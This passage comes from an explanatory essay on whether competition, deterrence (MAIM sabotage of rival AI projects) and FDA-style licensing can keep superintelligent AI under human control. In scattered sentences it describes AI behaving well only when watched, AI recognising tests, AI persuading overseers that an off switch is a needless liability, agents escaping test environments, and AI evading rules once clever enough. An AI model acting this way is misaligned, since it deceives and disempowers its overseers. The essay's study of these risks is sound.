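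| Leads were temporary | Boeing stayed in business after Airbus launched the A320neo first |
| Buyers or regulators could test the product | Trials showed whether a drug worked |

A constraint can survive without some of these conditions. American nuclear weapons have locks, even though there was no authority above the United States and the Soviet Union to require them. But superintelligence might lack all six conditions, which none of the earlier cases did.

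### Is a singleton the only substitute for a world authority?

The FDA can shut a drug company out of the American market, but nobody has similar power over the American or Chinese government. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that a voluntary halt to AI development would fail for this reason. Armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Without a way to verify compliance, each government would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

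Bostrom argues that all singletons share the ability to solve problems of this kind, including arms races. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton could enforce a few background conditions and go almost unnoticed while people ran their own affairs. Even if it only stopped people from building uncontrolled AI, that would be enough to address Dai's worry.

Even this narrow task takes enormous power, because the singleton has to detect and defeat every challenger. Whoever holds that power could use it for other purposes. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind-control technology might make a singleton permanent, and that trying to create one by force among well-armed rivals would also be dangerous. The argument also shows only that a singleton would be sufficient, not that it is necessary, because it doesn't rule out arrangements in which each state has its own reasons for holding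 back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes one such arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They would begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training data, then openly hack its cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total bill to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still bribe or blackmail an insider.

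In terms of the earlier test, sabotage is a penalty *p* that needs no common authority. How well it deters a government depends on how much that government values success. If a project costs $300 billion and rivals have an 80 percent chance of wrecking it, the project justifies its cost only if success is worth more than $1.5 trillion. A government that expected success to bring lasting dominance might value it far more than that, so the threat of sabotage is weakest against the governments with the most dangerous ambitions.

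*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but identifies other limits. Sabotage would probably slow AI down rather than stop it permanently, and it could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* also says the standoff is unlikely to last for decades. It recommends that states use the time to agree on inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied.

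MAIM is also poorly suited to Dai's problem. A foreign superintelligence threatens other states whether or not its owners control it, so those states would have reason to sabotage a careful project as well as a careless one. The plan also deliberately spares ordinary commercial AI, where a company could stop requiring human approval without alarming any foreign government.

### Learning from accidents

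The disasters that led to the 1938 drug law and the aviation reporting scheme killed a tiny share of the population, and society could write better rules afterward. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that people may get only one chance with AI that automates AI research, because if they lose control of it they can't go back to a safer version. They also can't rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster they are trying to prevent.

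Manhattan Project scientists faced a similar problem when they feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton chose three in a million. At that risk per test, 1,000 independent tests would carry a combined risk of 0.3 percent. If each test carried a 10 percent risk, disaster would be more likely than not by the seventh test.

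Smaller warnings may come first. Investigators could learn from the recent escapes of AI agents from test environments, as they do from near misses in aviation. How much they learn depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. They would learn little about a system that can hide its misbehaviour by studying one that isn't capable enough to do so.

A failure could also be survivable for a long time but hard to see. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes machines taking over work and decisions bit by bit while the economy grows and many people get richer, so there is no accident to investigate. The paper therefore suggests measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Another possible warning sign is a fall in the share of American national income that goes to workers, which has stayed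 near 60 percent for over a century.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption. A long pause in progress would give institutions time to adapt. A slow failure also leaves more chances to intervene than a sudden one, at least until people depend on AI for food and electricity and have forgotten how to manage without it.

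### The growing cost of human approval

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and a person then needs five days to check the result before the next project can begin. A rival does the same work without the check. Suppose AI then makes the work ten times as fast, and later a hundred times as fast, while the check still takes five days.

| Speed of the work | Days per project with the check | Days per project without it | Careful developer's pace compared with its rival's | Share of the rival's output that errors must ruin for the check to pay |
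|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 105 | 100 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 times faster | 15 | 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 times faster | 6 | 1 | 17% | 83% |

Suppose one AI developer has people spend five days checking each project, while its rival skips the check. If a project takes 100 days at human speed, the check adds only a modest delay, which is worthwhile if it prevents a few bad mistakes. If the AI works a hundred times faster, the careful developer finishes about 61 projects a year and its rival finishes 365. Making the AI even faster hardly helps the careful developer, because five-day checks allow at most 73 projects a year. For this reason, *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall well behind, perhaps so far that they can't compete at all. The pollution studies include no comparable case, because a chimney filter doesn't slow a factory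 down more as its machines improve.

The example assumes that the AI waits for each review, but it could start the next project while people were still checking the last one. Five teams of reviewers could then keep up with a project a day, and the careful developer would trail its rival by only five days if every project passed. If the reviewers rejected one project in ten, and the AI had to redo that project and the five it had meanwhile built on top of it, the developer would still move at 60 percent of its rival's pace. This works for designs and experiments because people can throw them away, but somebody has to approve a missile launch or a change to a power grid beforehand.

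Reviewers could also check fewer projects. If they examined one in ten, chosen at random, the average project would take a day and a half instead of six days. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) predicts that companies will go much further, having overseers check everything carefully at first but removing the oversight to save money after months or years without a correction.

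A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. After 1,000 decisions without a serious error, we still can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an error rate of nearly 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an AI making a million decisions a day would make almost 3,000 serious errors daily. The record is even weaker evidence if the AI behaves well only because it knows that people are checking.

A fixed five days may also be optimistic. As an AI becomes more capable than its reviewers, its plans become harder to understand, so a proper check could take longer. Using other AI systems to explain the plans and look for flaws is probably the most promising way to shorten the check, but reviewers would then have to trust those systems.

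Armies use rules of engagement to give approval in advance, so soldiers don't have to ask permission for every shot. People could likewise approve an AI's aims, budget and limits beforehand and require separate approval only for steps that nobody can undo. The burden of approval would then grow much more slowly than the AI's speed. But a soldier usually understands what a commander meant by an order, and people would have to be confident that the AI did too.

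### When the product takes part in politics

Companies have long tried to influence the rules that bind them, and Boeing hid facts from its regulator. Unlike an aircraft, a superintelligence could itself argue about the rules it is subject to, and it might be more persuasive than anyone who disagreed with it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power even if the AI doesn't scheme. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states do now. It could support people who had lost their jobs, but they would come to depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

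Hendrycks sees a further danger in natural selection, which requires variation, resemblance between generations, and traits that affect how widely a design spreads. AI meets all three requirements because companies customize their systems, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works. Hendrycks compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has more options, so it usually does better and other companies adopt it. Successful systems might also persuade their overseers that an off switch is a needless liability.

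Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish" because of their effects, not their motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to an AI that helps people build a smarter successor that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the evolution of AI need not resemble evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they can select for obedience and gentleness, as breeders do with domestic animals. Competition between companies doesn't automatically undo this, because customers want obedient systems too. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes a similar point. Few people want a ruthless assistant, and an owner could use contracts to reward an AI for good work, as employers do with staff. The post also challenged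 Hendrycks to produce a formal model. In Lo and Zhao's later model, helpful AI survives when people can tell which systems helped them, which supports a version of the domestication argument.

Breeders can select against biting because they can see which dogs bite, but an AI that only appears obedient may spread as easily as one that is obedient. Suppose an agent that breaks the law earns its owner $100,000 a year more than a law-abiding one, and the fine is $1 million. If the authorities catch 5 percent of lawbreaking agents each year, the expected fine is $50,000 a year and the lawbreaking design spreads. If they catch 15 percent, the expected fine is $150,000 a year and companies do better with the law-abiding design. Much of this dispute therefore depends on how well people can inspect AI.

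Some researchers expect AI to seek power even without selection, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if you survive and have resources. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures. If Boudry is right, people could avoid much of the danger by being careful about which systems they copy, but if the other researchers are right, even a carefully chosen system could resist the rules once it was clever enough.

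### Could a lead become permanent?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after the Second World War, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. In the early 1960s American leaders considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but China tested a bomb in 1964.

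An AI lead might last longer because AI could do the research that produces the next AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines 10,000 copies of an excellent AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, one year would bring a decade of progress. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Whether the gap between two developers widens depends on how progress accelerates. If both double their AI's ability every year and one is six months ahead, the leader's AI stays about 1.4 times as able as the follower's. Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then six, then three. After 22.5 months, the leader's AI is 16 times as able as it was at the start, while the follower's, six months behind on the same path, is only about 3.4 times as able. But if progress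 then levelled off, the follower would catch up six months later.

Fast progress alone therefore doesn't make a lead permanent. The leader also has to stop others from catching up, which Bostrom suggests it could do with its superior technology. Against a nuclear power, this would probably require neutralizing the other side's weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions sensors that could find hidden submarines and defences that could shoot down missiles. A leader would have to build and deploy such systems before its rivals noticed and reacted, and six months is very little time for that unless AI also transformed manufacturing.

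*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think that AI serving humans could compete with AI that doesn't. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an uncontrolled AI has the remaining 1 percent. Suppose also that the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the uncontrolled AI and an equally capable AI of its own. Each group can then copy almost anything the uncontrolled AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as that AI, so people together should keep 99 percent of the influence.

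The symmetry no longer holds if human control slows people's AI. If the uncontrolled AI's resources doubled every year while people's grew by 90 percent, the AI would catch up in about 90 years. If people's resources grew only a sixth as fast as the AI's, as in the hundredfold example, it would catch up in less than nine. A large head start gives people time to reduce this slowdown, but it doesn't protect them indefinitely.

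People also can't copy every strategy available to an uncontrolled AI. Such an AI could release a deadly pandemic and keep running, but an AI that served humans could not protect them by doing the same. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Dai argued that people make mistakes about what they want, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one pursuing its own aims. People may also fail to recognize a good strategy because it is too complicated for them.

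Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't have to judge every plan. The owner could ask the AI to gather resources and keep them under the owner's control, and decide later how to use them. This would avoid most of the delay in the approval example. But the owner would have to trust the AI's judgement about what counts as staying in control, and an owner who can't follow the AI's plans might not notice if that judgement was wrong.

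### Could a regulator license it?

Before drug laws, a company that paid for proper trials put itself at a disadvantage. Javorsky argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA reversed this incentive, and that a similar agency could do the same for AI. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development, and credits the FDA for America's dominance in biotechnology. The United States accounted for nearly 59 percent of the sector's global value in 2021, but public research money and high drug prices may explain much of that. Javorsky also acknowledges that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010.

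Carpenter (2024), a historian of the FDA, argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that approval regulation works for drugs because the regulator can identify, count and observe things in ways that may be much harder with AI.

| What the regulator needs | Drugs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A particular molecule | Users can adapt a model cheaply, and models may eventually build others |
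| An identifiable firm | The company that applies for approval | Few firms build the largest models, but a great many adapt or deploy them |
| Harms it can count | Cases of liver damage, for example | Catastrophes that have never happened |
| Development and tests it can observe | Registered trials in hospitals | Work that a laboratory can conceal, although large training runs use many chips and much electricity |

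Carpenter thinks the lack of countable harms may be the biggest obstacle. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. Nobody can run a similar trial in which 3,000 superintelligences control a country's power grid to see how many cause a disaster. Simulations would help, but a superintelligence, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is being tested.

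Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. A rejected drug also does little harm on a shelf, but a thief could copy a rejected AI model and run it.

Carpenter thinks licensing might still work. An AI regulator might use a proxy for safety, such as how easily testers can get a model to ignore its safeguards, just as the FDA accepts shrinking tumours as early evidence that a drug works. Regulators could also describe possible catastrophes in advance, as armies do in war games, so that they don't mistake the worst event so far for the worst possible one. Governments could start by making developers register their models and report incidents, then use what they learn to decide whether to require approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable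 to approval regulation for the most advanced AI, but it also recommends that governments prepare before applying it.

A drug company has good reason to be honest with the FDA because most of its future profits depend on products that the agency has yet to judge. A licensing agency would have similar influence over AI developers, because they also release new models regularly. But it would lose that influence over a developer whose superintelligence was so powerful that the developer no longer needed anyone's permission.

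### Where the comparison holds

Competition can encourage some kinds of safety, even between enemies, because a rival doesn't automatically gain by building an AI that it can't control. An AI that ignores orders is a poor weapon. It is also a poor product, since few companies would give important work to a system that might delete their records. InstructGPT, for example, was both safer and more popular than GPT-3.

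Commercial pressure encourages the kinds of reliability that an owner can notice. An AI that served its owner well for years and then turned on them would, until that day, sell just as well as one that never would. Reliability also differs from human approval. A company that trusts its AI may see no reason to keep paying people to check its work, so better reliability could speed up the removal of oversight.

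A shared danger gives rivals another reason to accept limits. An AI that escaped control would threaten the state that built it, just as an unauthorized Soviet launch would have brought retaliation on the Soviet Union. Suppose a state would gain 20 units by dropping its requirement for human approval, but would lose 1,000 if it lost control of its AI. If it believes that dropping the requirement would raise the risk of losing control by more than 2 percentage points, it will keep the requirement even if its rivals don't, and even without a world authority to force it.

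Governments would have very little evidence for estimating the risk, and the most optimistic one would act first. Suppose dropping human approval raises the risk by 3 percentage points, and a government will drop it if it estimates the increase at below 2. If each government independently has a one-in-five chance of estimating it that low, the chance that at least one drops human approval is 36 percent with two governments and 89 percent with ten. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when few states can build such a system, and when they all trust the same evidence about the danger.
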